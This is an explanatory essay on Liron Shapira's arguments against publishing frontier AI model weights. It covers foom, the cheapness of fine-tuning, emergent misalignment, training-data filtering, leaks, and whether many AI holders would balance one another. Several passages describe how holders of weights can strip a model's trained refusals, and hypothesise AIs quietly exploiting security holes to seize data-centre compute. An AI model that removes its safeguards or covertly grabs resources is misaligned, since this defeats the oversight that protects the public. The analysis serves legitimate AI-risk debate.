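# Liron Shapira's case against releasing the weights of frontier AI models

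## Who Liron Shapira is and what releasing a model's weights means

Liron Shapira is a technology entrepreneur who hosts *Doom Debates*, an interview show about whether artificial intelligence will destroy humanity. He thinks the risk is high, and he opposes publishing the weights of powerful models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them, along with suitable hardware and code, can run or modify the model. Meta began publishing the weights of its Llama models in 2023, and Chinese companies now publish the weights of stronger models.

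Shapira makes three arguments against releasing the weights. First, anyone who downloads a model can use it for any goal, and nobody can recall it. Second, if many people held powerful AI, they would not keep one another in check. Third, open models that follow close behind the leading ones speed up a race he already considers reckless. He has made these points mostly in interviews and live Q&As with his audience, and otherwise in posts on X, often in reply to someone else. Readers who want the whole case have to piece it together and sometimes supply a step he skipped.

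### The founder and his forecast

Shapira was about 20 when he found the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for about two decades that a machine much smarter than people would by default kill them. Shapira still agrees with him on nearly everything important. In December 2023, when he gave an interview that he later republished as *Who Was Liron Shapira BEFORE Doom Debates?*, he was running a counselling start-up, Relationship Hero, and arguing about AI on Twitter in his spare time. He started *Doom Debates* about six months later. He also co-hosts The AI Risk Network's weekly news programme, *Warning Shots*, with John Sherman and Michael Zafiris, and has volunteered with PauseAI, a group that campaigns for an international halt to training the most powerful AI systems.

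People in this debate often state their P(doom), a personal estimate of the probability that AI ends in catastrophe. In the 2023 interview, Shapira put his at 50% by 2040, with a range of 10% to 90%. He explained that the range is wide because he has several quite different futures in mind, such as one where governments coordinate and stop AI and another where everybody accelerates. In mid-2026, in *Living with a 50% P(AI Doom)*, he gave 50% again, but by 2050.

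That ten-year delay hardly changes his forecast. In 2023 he would have gone to about 60% for 2060, so a straight line between his two older figures gives 55% for 2050, and he says he is flexible by tens of points. His figures in the 2026 interview also put most of the danger in the near term, with a 40% chance of a loss of control by the early 2030s and a 10% chance of a sudden takeoff within a year or two.

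Shapira defines doom slightly more broadly than extinction, as the permanent loss of more than 99% of the value the future could have held. He also offers a simpler test, which is whether the future will contain less value than the present does. He doesn't ask others to share his estimate of 50%. He considers 12%, the figure he remembers from Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin, perfectly sane, but scorns estimates such as 0.01%. Someone who put the probability at 10% and accepted the rest of his reasoning would still have ample reason to oppose releasing weights, so that dispute doesn't depend on whether 50% is right.

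### Why he expects foom

The forecast rests on a prediction that AI will rapidly reach superintelligence, meaning it will far exceed human ability at nearly every kind of problem. Shapira usually calls this rapid rise "foom." In a foom, AI improves itself faster than people can respond.

His argument for it in 2023 began with the claim that intelligence can go far beyond the human level. Theorists have described an ideal reasoner, AIXI, that would draw every inference its evidence allows and always choose the action with the best predicted result. No real computer could carry out the calculation, but the ideal shows how far above us the limit is. People are slow to work out even things they could understand. Shapira remarked that an intelligent person in 1800 could have followed the theory of relativity if someone had explained it. Next he argued that surpassing human intelligence is probably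 not hard. Evolution got from the other apes to people in a few steps and with little genetic information, and he thinks our heads would have kept growing if not for the width of the birth canal and the energy a brain needs. Finally, he argued that an AI system would have a reason to make itself smarter. If it were better than people at finding actions that serve a goal, it would notice that becoming smarter helps with almost any goal. He regards this last step as a matter of logic that one could draw on a whiteboard.

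The headroom is hard to dispute. The evolutionary evidence supports Shapira's case less strongly than he suggests, since natural selection had an immense amount of time, and a machine would have to repeat the feat quickly with limited chips and electricity. Shapira concedes part of this, telling his interviewer that he would stop expecting doom for a couple of decades if progress really did require data centres a thousand or a million times larger.

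By 2026 Shapira was putting more weight on a break in the trend. He grants that today's systems are helpful nearly all the time, and he would hate to be without them. But they stall and wait for the next instruction, and nobody can tell one to make a billion dollars unaided. Once AI can steer events from start to finish better than a person can, he expects the reliable helpfulness to disappear. He calls this the Icarus curve, because the flight gets better and better until the wings melt.

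This kind of forecast is hard to test because it predicts years of good behaviour, so those years are little evidence against it. In 2023 he thought GPT-5 might reach the level of danger. In mid-2026, after GPT-5's release, he still placed the threshold in the future. But he has said he would change his view substantially if an AI were better than people at solving problems in general, good enough to outdo a human chief executive, and still did not foom.

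Another point Shapira made in the 2023 interview connects foom with the question of weights. He said that in a system that can pursue arbitrary goals, the machinery for achieving them is enormous, while the statement of the goal is tiny, perhaps a few sentences of English. A developer might stop at what seems a safe point, and then a hacker could take the system and make a small change that sets it off. Shapira was talking about theft and accident. Applying his point to release is this report's inference, though a small step, because a developer who publishes weights gives each recipient the machinery and lets them supply the goal.

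### Closed laboratories are no exception

Shapira opposes open weights, but he is not an ally of the companies that keep their weights secret. He did not endorse the building of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, though he was content to use it once it existed. When an interviewer asked him in 2026 whether it matters who creates human-level AI, he answered "Not in the world today", unless the builder understood far better than anyone now does how to make an AI do what we want. Most of his probability of doom comes from the first superintelligent systems not caring what humanity wants, which could happen whether they run in a guarded data centre or on a stranger's desktop.

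Shapira wants AI development to stop. He defends an international treaty, reached by democratic means, with lawful force used only against a violator who refuses every peaceful demand. In an April 2026 episode of *Warning Shots*, he supported the friction that moratoria on new data centres would create, but admitted that it is somewhat inconsistent to hold back if China does not. According to the notes The AI Risk Network published for a later episode, his larger worry is whether humanity can pause at all.

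Still, he prefers few holders to many. In 2023 he favoured a trusted Manhattan Project, in which first-rate scientists would work together on AI as seriously as their predecessors worked on the atomic bomb. He accepted that such centralisation was unpleasant but thought the alternative was worse. In the April episode, Zafiris said that the difference between American, Chinese and open-source AI stops mattering once systems can improve themselves. Shapira's opposition to release makes sense only if the difference matters for some time before that.

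### What the holder of a model's weights has

A language model turns text into numbers and puts them through a very long series of multiplications and additions. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. They start out random, and training adjusts them repeatedly until the output is good. Everything the model has learned is in the weights, and the code that runs them is short and fairly generic by comparison. Training may cost an enormous sum, but it produces a large file that people can copy.

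With a closed model, the weights stay on servers that the developer controls or licenses. Users send requests through an app or a programming interface and get answers. The developer can record requests, refuse some of them, close accounts, alter the model overnight or withdraw it. It can also let customers adjust the model on terms it sets.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. Whoever downloads them can run the model on a machine of their choice, where the developer can't see how it is used or switch it off. They can also study the model's inner workings, remove any filters around it, and give copies away. They can fine-tune it too, which means training it further to change its behavior, at far less cost than the original training. Developers of open models encourage this. *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), from the maintainers of PyTorch, a widely used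 AI toolkit, advertises support for two fine-tuning methods, one that trains the model on worked examples and one that rewards it for good results.

Most private individuals still lack the hardware to run the largest models, but this obstacle is shrinking. Muse Spark Open, which Meta released in October 2026, has 816 billion weights and uses 42 billion of them for each token, the fragment of text a model handles at one step. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), the whole model fits on two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each, or a little over one byte of memory per weight. People without such machines can rent the model from several hosting companies.

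Journalists and companies often call this "open source", as Confino did in *Mark Zuckerberg just made Meta’s A.I. models open source* (2023). Strictly, open-source software comes with what a programmer needs to study and rebuild it, and with a licence that lets people use it as they like. Llama met neither condition. The Columbia Journalism Review's *Meta wants an open AI world* explained that users could see and modify the weights but could not see the data Meta trained them on. Meta also barred companies with more than 700 million monthly users from using Llama 2 freely, a clause aimed at its largest competitors. In 2024 the Open Source Initiative, which coined the term, accused Meta of polluting it. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, compared the critics to people who insist that only vinyl counts as good music.

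The dispute barely matters to Shapira's argument, because the weights alone are enough to run or retrain a model, and a licence only restrains people who intend to follow it. Withholding the training data doesn't make the model harder to misuse, though it does make it harder to audit.

### From Llama to Muse

Meta initially restricted access to Llama, its family of language models. *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama* (Goldman, 2024) gives the fullest account. In November 2022, Meta released Galactica, a chatbot trained on scientific texts, but withdrew it after three days of ridicule over invented citations and worse faults. It was more careful with the first Llama, in February 2023, requiring researchers to apply for access and prohibiting commercial use. Within weeks, someone leaked the full weights online. Meta sent takedown requests to sites that hosted them, but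 copies kept spreading. Two US senators wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, to complain about the risk of fraud and malware.

The leak also showed that many developers wanted such a model, and Meta's executives debated for weeks what to do with the next one. Yann LeCun, the company's chief AI scientist, and Joelle Pineau, a vice-president of research, argued that outside developers would improve an open model faster and more cheaply than Meta could alone. Their opponents asked how the company would charge for something it had given away, and who would be responsible if a criminal used the model for hacking. Zuckerberg sided with LeCun, and on 18 July 2023 Meta released Llama 2 for research and commercial use.

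Zuckerberg said publicly that openness would speed up innovation. A year later, in an essay on open source, he explained the business reasons. Meta's business does not depend on selling access to models, so giving one away costs it far less than it would cost OpenAI. A free standard would also protect Meta from depending on a rival's closed system, as it had with Apple's and Google's app stores. He and his allies also argued that open models are safer than closed ones. Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook and became a large donor to AI safety work, disagreed in terms close to Shapira's. He told Goldman that he did not object to open models as such, but did not think it appropriate "to keep releasing ever more powerful versions".

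The policy then wavered. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) reported a clean break in April 2026, when Meta kept the first model of its new Muse family proprietary but promised open ones later. In August Meta released the open-weight Muse Glimmer, which was small enough to run on a laptop. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Introducing Muse Glimmer* (2026), welcomed its permissive Apache 2.0 licence as an improvement on Llama's. Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay the same day. As Nolan reported in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (2026), he argued that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI, and that the right answer to Chinese open models was better American ones. He also promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then the most advanced model Meta had on the market.

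Meta kept the promise on 15 October 2026, when it released the weights of Spark 1.2 as Muse Spark Open, with additional safety training and some limits on commercial use. Three days earlier, Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) had introduced the company's most capable models, which Meta offered through its programming interface and its coding product. Meta therefore releases the weights of strong models again, but sells access to its strongest. Shapira's complaint is about frontier models, the most capable in existence at a given time, so it fits Meta's present conduct less exactly than it fitted the Llama years.

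Shapira's case also applies to developers other than Meta. Meta calls Muse Spark Open the most capable US open-weight model, but the strongest open-weight models now come from Chinese laboratories, including Moonshot AI, the maker of Kimi K3. In late 2024, Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI told Goldman that more than 90% of the open models in use derived from Meta's Llama. Shapira would have gotten much of what he wanted if Zuckerberg had decided then to stop releasing weights, but the same decision today would not affect the best open models.

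## Whether a released model can be kept safe

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests and to behave well in situations nobody planned for. Shapira's first argument against release is that this training doesn't bind the people who download the weights. Pieced together from several conversations, it runs as follows:

1. A sufficiently capable AI is a general engine for reaching goals.
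2. The goal is a small part of the system, and someone can replace it without rebuilding the rest.
3. Whoever holds the weights can make that replacement.
4. Nobody can recall the copies.
5. So the developer's work on alignment does not bind later holders.

The first two steps come from Shapira's December 2023 interview with the podcaster Theo Jaffee, and the third extends a remark he made there about a hacker. The claim about recall is the standard argument against publishing weights, not a quotation from him. The conclusion is a reconstruction.

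### An engine for any goal

Shapira gave his fullest account of the engine that same month, in a post called *Goal completeness is like Turing completeness for AGI*. He calls an AI goal-complete if it can take an arbitrary goal and produce actions that effectively steer the future toward it. The name is modelled on Turing completeness, the property of a computer that can run any program. In the 1970s, arcade games such as Breakout had circuits that could play only one game. Manufacturers later found it easier to put general-purpose chips in their products and write software for each one, so the chip in an electric toothbrush now has the same basic design as the computer that guided Apollo to the Moon. Shapira expects AI to develop the same way, toward one powerful goal engine and a little code to steer it.

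Commenters raised two objections. One reader cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no method of pursuing goals beats random action when averaged over every possible goal. Shapira thought this pedantic. He was right, because nobody wants nearly any of those goals, most of which resemble putting each atom in the universe at some exact location.

A computer engineer made a better objection, which was that engineers would put safeguards around an unreliable AI or use a narrower one. He had examined the design of a water heater whose designer did not trust the control chip and had added a fuse to cut the heat if the chip failed. Shapira replied that general-purpose chips had turned out to be no less reliable than special circuits, and that he expected the same of goal-complete AI. The engineer's point seems sound for products that a careful company builds and sells, but it offers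 little reassurance about published weights, because whoever downloads them decides whether to add safeguards.

Shapira credits much of his view to *Steering systems*, a post by Max H. According to the post, training GPT-4 took hundreds of engineers and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but a single developer can write the short script that turns such a model into an agent. *Steering systems* also describes a more powerful system with three main parts. One predicts how an action would change the world, another scores the resulting world, and the third proposes plans worth exploring. Each part might be harmless alone, but if someone supplies a bad scoring rule, by mistake or just to see what happens, the combined system will pursue whatever outcomes that rule scores highly.

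Max H did not think secrecy would solve this, since one curious researcher inside a laboratory could assemble the same thing. The argument therefore counts against building the parts as well as publishing them, and Shapira opposes both.

Jaffee pressed Shapira for evidence that flipping one bit in a huge neural network could cause a foom. Shapira had none and said he did not mean one bit literally. Instead, he drew an analogy to an air force that loads nuclear bombs onto planes with a button on board that turns off a fail-safe. Such an air force, he argued, is close to disaster even on days when nothing happens. He added that the analogy might not apply to GPT-4, which was not very dangerous to begin with.

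In a 2026 live show, Shapira compared an AI to a car, whose engine will take it wherever the steering wheel points. Today's language models are only partly like this. Anyone can type a different instruction without changing the machinery that carries it out. But a model's tendency to refuse some instructions comes from training and sits in the same weights as everything else the model has learned, so someone who has the weights can't simply remove it as a separate part. Shapira's argument works on real models only if changing that tendency is cheap and leaves the model's abilities mostly intact.

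### The exchange with roon

In late 2024, Shapira put the argument to roon, a pseudonymous member of OpenAI's technical staff, in a debate that The Cognitive Revolution republished as *roon's Heroic Duty*. He granted, for the sake of argument, that OpenAI, Anthropic and other closed developers were doing a great job of alignment, then asked whether some version of Llama wouldn't still be "like a missile that you can just point at any goal".

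"That's entirely possible," roon answered. He predicted that Meta would not publish its models forever. He saw Llama 3 as a way to attract researchers and doubted that Meta would give away a model that proved hugely valuable. He also thought that, past a certain level, making a model immediately available to the whole world would be irresponsible. Two years later his prediction looks half right, since Meta now sells access to its strongest model and publishes the weights of a weaker one.

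Shapira noticed that this was a weak defence of release. He asked whether roon's forecast, a 99% chance that humanity survives, depended on Meta coming to its senses. It did not, roon replied, because publishing Llama 4 would not guarantee doom. Someone would have to take the model and "spend a lot of compute aligning it to some new objective", he said, such as building the best bioweapon on Earth. Shapira did not challenge this and moved on to whether AI would surpass the mathematician Terence Tao.

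They came back to open models about ten minutes later. Shapira had been arguing that AI systems tend to become more single-minded, because pursuing a subtask more ruthlessly gets better results. Even if the good laboratories resisted this, he asked, wouldn't open models become more single-minded? "But even the open source models are pretrained," roon replied. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict an enormous amount of human writing. Roon thought that a model absorbs human attitudes along with the language, and that an open model keeps them. Shapira said "Fair" and asked instead what happens when businesses compete with AI, which led roon to say he hoped many AIs would balance one another.

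Shapira should have challenged both replies more. The one about pretraining has some force, since anyone who wants a model to behave monstrously has to work against part of what it learned from humanity's books. But those books also contain a great deal of cruelty, fraud and warfare. In his introduction for The Cognitive Revolution, host Nathan Labenz recalled using an early GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained to be helpful but not yet to be safe. He found such models "often shockingly amoral". Pretraining had given that model an understanding of morality, but OpenAI had to do more work before the model reliably acted on it.

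Shapira had heard a version of this reply a year earlier, when Jaffee suggested to him that a model trained on overwhelmingly kind text would be kind. Shapira objected that one can't infer the character of a product from the process that made it, since natural selection is cut-throat yet produced people who donate kidneys to strangers. Jaffee pointed out that this example was rather encouraging. Shapira agreed that nice AIs were possible and denied only that nice data guarantees them. Whether training on kind text produces a kind model is therefore a question for experiment, and Labenz's experience is evidence on Shapira's side.

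### How much computing it takes to redirect a model

The reply about compute can be checked with arithmetic. A common rule of thumb puts the number of operations in a training run at 6 × the number of weights × the number of tokens. Each token costs about two operations per weight on its way through the model, and about four more to work out how the weights should change. Llama 3.1 405B was Meta's largest open model when the two men spoke. It has 405 billion weights, and Meta trained it on roughly 15 trillion tokens:

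6 × 405 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations

Suppose that someone then fine-tunes it on 100 million tokens, which is as much text as several hundred novels:

6 × 405 billion × 100 million ≈ 2.4 × 10²⁰ operations

The second run needs about 1/150,000 of the computing of the first. That is about a week's work for one data-centre chip sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, but a model this size doesn't fit on one chip, so in practice several dozen chips would do the job in a few hours. These figures leave out failed attempts, the labour of preparing the text, and methods that reward a model for good results, which need more computing because the model has to produce many attempts for each lesson. Even if all of that made the second run a hundred times more expensive, it would still cost less than a thousandth as much as the first.

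Years earlier, in an email that Willison (2024) quoted on his blog, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever had worried that openness would help someone unscrupulous who had "access to overwhelming amount of hardware". He was writing about sharing the science of AI. Someone who has the finished weights needs far less hardware than someone who has only the science, because the developer has already paid for the training.

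So roon was wrong about compute if redirecting a model means changing which requests it refuses. He was closer to the truth about his own example, designing a weapon, because that takes knowledge and skill, and removing a model's refusals won't supply them if it lacks them.

Changing a model's behaviour is easier than teaching it a new ability because the model can already produce most of the behaviour. A pretrained model has learned to continue all kinds of text, including a villain's speech and a doctor's advice. Safety training makes some continuations more likely and others less likely, and further training can change these likelihoods again. To gain an ability it lacks, the model has to learn new facts and methods, which usually takes many more examples, and for some skills nobody has written the examples down.

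A remark by roon in the same debate supports this. He said that chat models often behave sensibly in situations nothing like their training. Trolls keep inventing political trick questions that no developer prepared for, and the models extrapolate from what they were taught about how to behave. This helps developers, because a limited amount of training shapes a model's behavior very widely, but a stranger's training can have equally wide effects. Roon also called it "just obvious" that enough pressure to succeed at some task, without guardrails, would probably misalign a model.

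Researchers have seen bad lessons spread like this, and they call the effect emergent misalignment. A model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad conduct, such as writing code with hidden security flaws, can start to behave badly on subjects unrelated to code. This partly supports Shapira's case, because it shows that a small amount of training can undo much more of a developer's work than the person doing it intended, so someone could release a broadly malicious model by accident. But Shapira's engine would pursue its new goal competently and to the end, and erratic malice is no evidence that a model would do that.

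The third step of the argument therefore holds for present models in a limited form. Anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards the developer trained into them, leaving a model that no longer refuses harmful requests but has the same abilities as before. The danger depends on those abilities, so some defenders of open models propose limiting them instead.

### Leaving the dangerous knowledge out

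The programmer Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the Redis database and blogs as antirez, thinks AI may soon be very dangerous, but he considers open models the mildest of the risks. One of his reasons is that once models become dangerous in a field such as biology, a developer can remove certain branches of science from the training text and still release a model that is useful for other work. He notes that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, accepts this too, though the two disagree about much else.

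Filtering dangerous subjects out of the training data is a better defence than teaching a model to refuse. A model trained to refuse still contains the dangerous knowledge, so an attacker only has to remove the refusals. If the model never learned the subject, the attacker has to teach it, which is harder, and roon's reply becomes reasonable.

The missing material still exists elsewhere, however. A holder could collect it and train the model on it, and by the estimate above, 100 million tokens would not cost much to process. Finding the right texts and judging whether they are sound would be harder, especially for a non-expert. A holder could also skip the training and put the relevant documents into the prompt. Antirez answers that a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and that documents in the prompt can't make up for a field missing from its training. That is plausible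 for a whole science, but it is less reassuring when the holder already knows the field and lacks only a few details, or when the model has enough neighbouring science to understand the documents.

Antirez also wants the maintainers of open-source software to have AI that can find security holes, because attackers will have it. But finding a hole to fix it takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit it, so a developer can't filter out the attacker's skill without also removing the maintainer's. The same is true of persuasion and of the long-range planning that worries Shapira most. Filtering works best on subjects that are dangerous, specialised and of little use to everyone else, which may be true of parts of biology but isn't true of general problem-solving.

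Shapira has a broader objection to any plan that relies on keeping an AI ignorant. In *Live Q&A* in April 2026, a caller proposed training a model on an invented world so that it would know nothing about humans or its own situation. Shapira welcomed the research but did not expect this approach to hold back a superintelligence, which would investigate its situation and notice signs that someone had hidden things. He drew on his knowledge of computer security, where websites that try to block malicious code keep discovering combinations of characters that get past the block.

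This objection seems right about a system that can rediscover whatever its makers withheld, but it is weak against filtering the models companies release now, which can't reconstruct a laboratory science by reasoning alone. Filtering could therefore make release safer for some years and still fail at the point where Shapira expects the real danger.

### Why nobody can take a model back

Developers who keep their weights closed often give the reason that they would lose control over downloaded copies, according to *Beyond Release* (2025), a paper on how people gain access to AI systems. The two senators who complained to Zuckerberg about the first Llama made the same point, writing that such models, once public, "will always be available to bad actors".

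Licences do little to change this. Transformer's *Meta’s AI ‘safeguards’ are an elaborate fiction* reported that Meta did not respond when asked how it enforced Llama's terms of use, and that the reporter found no public case of enforcement.

Permanence matters because developers have to decide on release before they know everything a model can do. They test it with the tools available at the time, but the people who download it may alter it and will have better tools next year. If Max H is right that a short script can supply most of a system's ability to act, a published model's abilities can grow even though its weights stay the same. A developer who discovers this after publishing the weights can only warn people, whereas it could still change or restrict a closed model.

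Before releasing a model, a developer could test altered versions of it, including ones trained to be as harmful as possible. This would answer part of the objection, and it is a far better test than checking whether the unaltered model refuses harmful requests. It would not cover techniques invented after the release.

### Closed models leak too

Antirez thinks that critics of open models focus on the wrong risk: "The real risk is leaks, not releases." A closed model is just a few terabytes of data, and one insider with access and bad intentions could leak it. That would create the situation that critics of release fear, perhaps with a model that had never gone through the testing that comes before publication. Open models, by contrast, usually come out after similar ones have been available through an interface for some time.

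He is right that secrecy is fragile, as the leak of the first Llama showed. According to AI Frontiers, an online magazine, once AGI (roughly, AI with human-level ability across the board) is widely available, its guardrails would be "as good as gone", whether it got out "by design or by breach".

But a closed model might never leak. If it had a 30% chance of leaking during the years when it mattered, publishing it would raise the chance that outsiders held it from 30% to 100%. The decision to publish would make little difference only if a leak were nearly inevitable. Leaked models also tend to reach fewer people, because a thief who wants an advantage has good reason not to share the model, though the Llama leak shows that this isn't always so.

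A leak could be worse than publication in one way, because the thief might get a stronger model than any company would publish, and nobody else would know to prepare for it. This risk is a strong case for better security at the laboratories, and antirez uses it to argue for common rules and an international safety organisation, but it doesn't make publication safe. One of the two dangers antirez fears most is a few individuals setting off a catastrophe, for instance with a virus, and such people could download a published model more easily than they could steal an unpublished one.

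A caller to the 2026 live show, using the name Williawa, pointed out a more serious gap in the argument. If a company builds the first superintelligence and aligns it, he argued, the company would use it to stop terrorists from building a rogue one, and it would no longer matter how easily someone could replace a model's goal. Shapira accepted that this was conceivable and that his point about the hacker might then be irrelevant. But he doubts that alignment will succeed, and he asked whether a world under one company's control would be a happy outcome.

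The concession does little to weaken his case against releasing weights, because Williawa's scenario depends on the first company staying ahead. If that company published its superintelligence, everyone else would have one too. Shapira told the caller that somebody would then ask it to make them emperor or to give the Earth back to the animals.

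## Whether many holders of powerful AI would keep one another in check

Advocates of open models argue that if someone asked a superintelligence to make them emperor, everyone else could use their own superintelligences to resist. They worry instead about a world where only one company or government has powerful AI.

### The case for many holders

Emad Mostaque is as pessimistic about AI as Shapira but argues for making it open. He co-founded Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. His P(doom) is 50%, and in 2023 he signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause their largest experiments. He told Shapira, in *Emad Mostaque Has A 50% P(Doom) & A Plan To Lower It*, that humanity would probably have a better chance if everyone had their own AI. He expects AI to run courts, teach children and manage people's health, and thinks this will end very badly if a few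 people build the systems and control access to them. His new company, Intelligent Internet, plans to set up utility-like firms, owned by the citizens of each state, to run open-source AI for governments and households.

Ben Brooks, once Stability AI's head of public policy, made a similar argument in AI Frontiers in 2025. He warned that withholding the best models because of speculative risks could produce a digital feudalism in which everyone else depends on the few companies that own the models. Investors have also backed the idea of open AI. In *This $85M-Backed Founder Claims Open Source AGI is Safe*, Shapira (2025) debated Himanshu Tyagi, an engineering professor whose open-source platform, Sentient, had raised $85 million.

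Ben Goertzel, who helped establish AGI as a research field, told Shapira in *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER* that the worst danger will come between the first human-level AI and superintelligence, when people will be trying to use these systems for their own ends. He asked whether it would be better for groups in every country to do as they like with human-level AI or for Trump, Xi and Putin to each control one such system. He did not think a wise and democratic world government was a realistic option.

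Shapira had asked Goertzel, "How does the balance of superhuman power work?" Shapira said he would love a decentralised future but couldn't picture a stable one. Goertzel described a "mindplex", something between a mind and a society. He said superintelligent AIs could exchange parts of their minds directly, so they would understand one another far better than people do. They would cooperate because agents who share ideas solve more problems than agents who hide them.

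When Shapira asked about a mindplex of selfish AIs, Goertzel agreed that it could be malevolent. He has a mathematical argument that a compassionate AI with the right design would probably stay compassionate as it improved itself, but he has not convinced himself that a nasty one would turn kind. His optimism therefore depends on the AIs caring about people to begin with, and having many of them doesn't ensure that they will. He also said he would double the speed of all AI research if he could, because he expects his own group to get to AGI first.

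Roon made a similar retreat in the debate that The Cognitive Revolution republished. He compared competing AIs to quantitative trading firms, which will do almost anything for money but have rivals who profit from their mistakes. He did not guarantee that the AIs would balance out. His comparison also includes an exchange with its own rules and a government above it, and nobody has built either for AIs running on private machines. Shapira then described a few AIs finding unknown security holes and quietly seizing a tenth of the computing power in the world's data centres. Roon wondered whether the right response was to race to develop that ability first and patch the holes, and he accepted Shapira's summary of his plan as being on the good team and getting there first. When pressed, both Goertzel and roon rely more on a well-meaning winner than on a balance among competing AIs.

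Shapira unintentionally gave a better argument for balance when he told roon that people behave decently partly because any group can gang up on one person: "we can all kill one another in our sleep." He meant that people could not restrain a superintelligence this way, and roon agreed. But many AIs of similar strength might restrain one another. This could protect humanity only if the AIs remained similar in strength and people could survive their rivalry.

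### The arms race Shapira expects

Shapira doubts the rivalry would be survivable. Shapira (2026) defended this view against challengers from the audience at the LessOnline conference in Berkeley in June 2026, claiming that "the equilibrium is lethal" even if developers learn to align superintelligence. By aligned he meant only that each AI does what its owner wants.

Shapira asked the audience to imagine that everybody has a genie. Nobody has a decisive advantage, so everyone keeps trying to get more power. He compared this to a nuclear arms race with 50 parties instead of two, where nobody knows how many weapons the others have and all of them are about to get more. Even a purely defensive step, such as one party starting to build a shield, can then start a war, because the others have one last chance to attack before the shield's owner can bomb them safely.

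The first challenger pointed out that nuclear weapons have existed for decades without wiping us out. Shapira had addressed this in 2023, when he put the risk of nuclear catastrophe at about 1% a year. At that rate, the chance of getting through 80 years without one is 0.99⁸⁰, or about 45%, so our survival so far could be luck. The calculation fairly shows how little the record proves, but it doesn't show that the risk is 1%, and a much smaller figure would fit the record better.

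The challenger also expected rogue AIs to cause mass death but not extinction, because other AIs would oppose them. Shapira answered that a complicated transition with many parties is "extremely scary and deadly" by default, but at this point he gave no argument for extinction in particular. He conceded that a single dominant AI, if aligned, could prevent war by denying everyone else the means to compete. He also conceded that if all the parties were intelligent enough to foresee how a war would end, they would negotiate and divide up the universe instead. He thinks war would come before they were that intelligent. Goertzel also fears this period most, and the mindplex arrives only after it.

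Earlier in the session, Shapira had given another reason to doubt that a balance among AIs would protect people. He borrowed the economist Robin Hanson's idea that humanity lives in a "dream time", an unusual period when resources are plentiful and competition is weak. Once AIs compete to copy themselves and gather resources, he expects those that set land aside for humans to lose ground to those that don't. A challenger named Peter had just offered the spotted owl as a counterexample, since people leave valuable forests unlogged for its sake. But loggers spare those forests because a government requires all of them to, so none gains by cheating. A world of independent AIs would have no common authority to make them all protect humans in the same way.

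The number of holders also matters. Asked how many powers he had in mind, Shapira said five or more, but that it "could easily be 5,000". Suppose, purely for illustration, that each holder has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of starting a catastrophe, whether from malice, madness or carelessness, and that these chances are independent:

- With 5 holders, the yearly risk is 1 − 0.9999⁵, or about 0.05%.
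- With 5,000 holders, it is 1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 39%.

If defences stopped 99 of every 100 attempts, the second figure would fall to about 0.5% a year, which is still a one-in-three chance of catastrophe over 80 years. When the yearly risk is small, it roughly equals the number of holders times the attempts each makes in a year times the share of attempts that succeed. So if there were a thousand times as many holders, defences would have to cut the share of attempts that succeed to a thousandth of what it was to keep the risk the same. The extra holders can help build those defences, and advocates of release are betting that they will help enough.

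### Whether anyone would stay level with the leader

The strongest challenge at LessOnline was that a world of many superintelligent powers would never come about. William, a challenger, said that the leading laboratories are perhaps a month ahead of the next few. If the first superintelligence is aligned, he argued, it will foresee all the trouble rivals could cause, and a month should be enough time to stop them. Marius, another challenger, added that someone arguing for doom has to justify the assumption that there will be many powers.

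Shapira had no good answer. He told William that he also expects a fast foom, which makes a single winner more likely. He told Marius that he hadn't thought about whether one winner was the most likely outcome and could go either way, though he suggested that rivals who saw a foom starting might still sabotage it. The lethal equilibrium therefore needs more support than he gave it to serve as a step in an argument that humanity is probably doomed.

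Vitalik Buterin told the 80,000 Hours podcast that whether many holders of powerful AI would keep one another in check depends on how their AIs grow. If every AI grows exponentially, the ratios of power between them stay the same, but if growth is faster than exponential, a small lead widens. In his worst case, someone discovers a "magic leap", such as a hundredfold gain in computing, and uses it to find all the other improvements before anyone else.

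In an invented example, a leader starts with an ability of 1.1 and a follower with 1.0. If both grow exponentially at the same rate, the leader stays 10% ahead forever. But if each AI's rate of growth equals the square of its ability, because smarter systems are better at making themselves smarter, an AI that starts at x₀ has an ability of x₀ / (1 − x₀t) at time t. When t reaches 0.9, the follower is at 10 and the leader is at 110, so the 10% lead has become an elevenfold one. Shapira's foom is growth of this second kind, and a balance of power between AIs could not survive it for long.

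Publishing the leader's weights would only partly close the gap with its followers, because a company with a data centre could run thousands of copies of a model that a private person can barely run once, and could use them to develop the next model. The first LessOnline challenger found this reassuring. He argued that larger actors will always have more of whatever AI needs and tend to be more stable than small ones. But if he is right about their advantage, releasing weights does much less to break up monopolies than its advocates hope.

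Mostaque thinks computing power will matter less than this. He told Shapira that the world already has enough of it to build superintelligence, and that a Qwen model with 27 billion weights, small enough for a good desktop computer, matched the previous summer's best models. If he is right, ordinary people could stand up to large companies, but terrorists would gain power too. An advocate of release who wants to avoid both terrorism and domination by a giant has to hope that computing power is scarce enough to hold back small attackers but plentiful enough for several large powers to compete. Those powers could exist without anyone publishing weights.

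Another challenger, Ishan, inadvertently strengthened the case against release. He agreed that if everyone had an AI able to wipe out humanity, "some crazy person will click the button", but he couldn't see how everyone would get one. He thought superintelligence would probably need huge data centres at first, and he saw no reason for a leading laboratory to give away the secret of making it smaller. Shapira complained that Ishan was rejecting his premise. He could have replied that companies already publish the weights of strong models, and that continuing to do so up to the level Ishan described would be one way for everyone to get such an AI. The audience's best objections give reasons to think that powerful AI won't spread widely, but none gives a reason to think it would be safe if it did.

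### What decides between attack and defence

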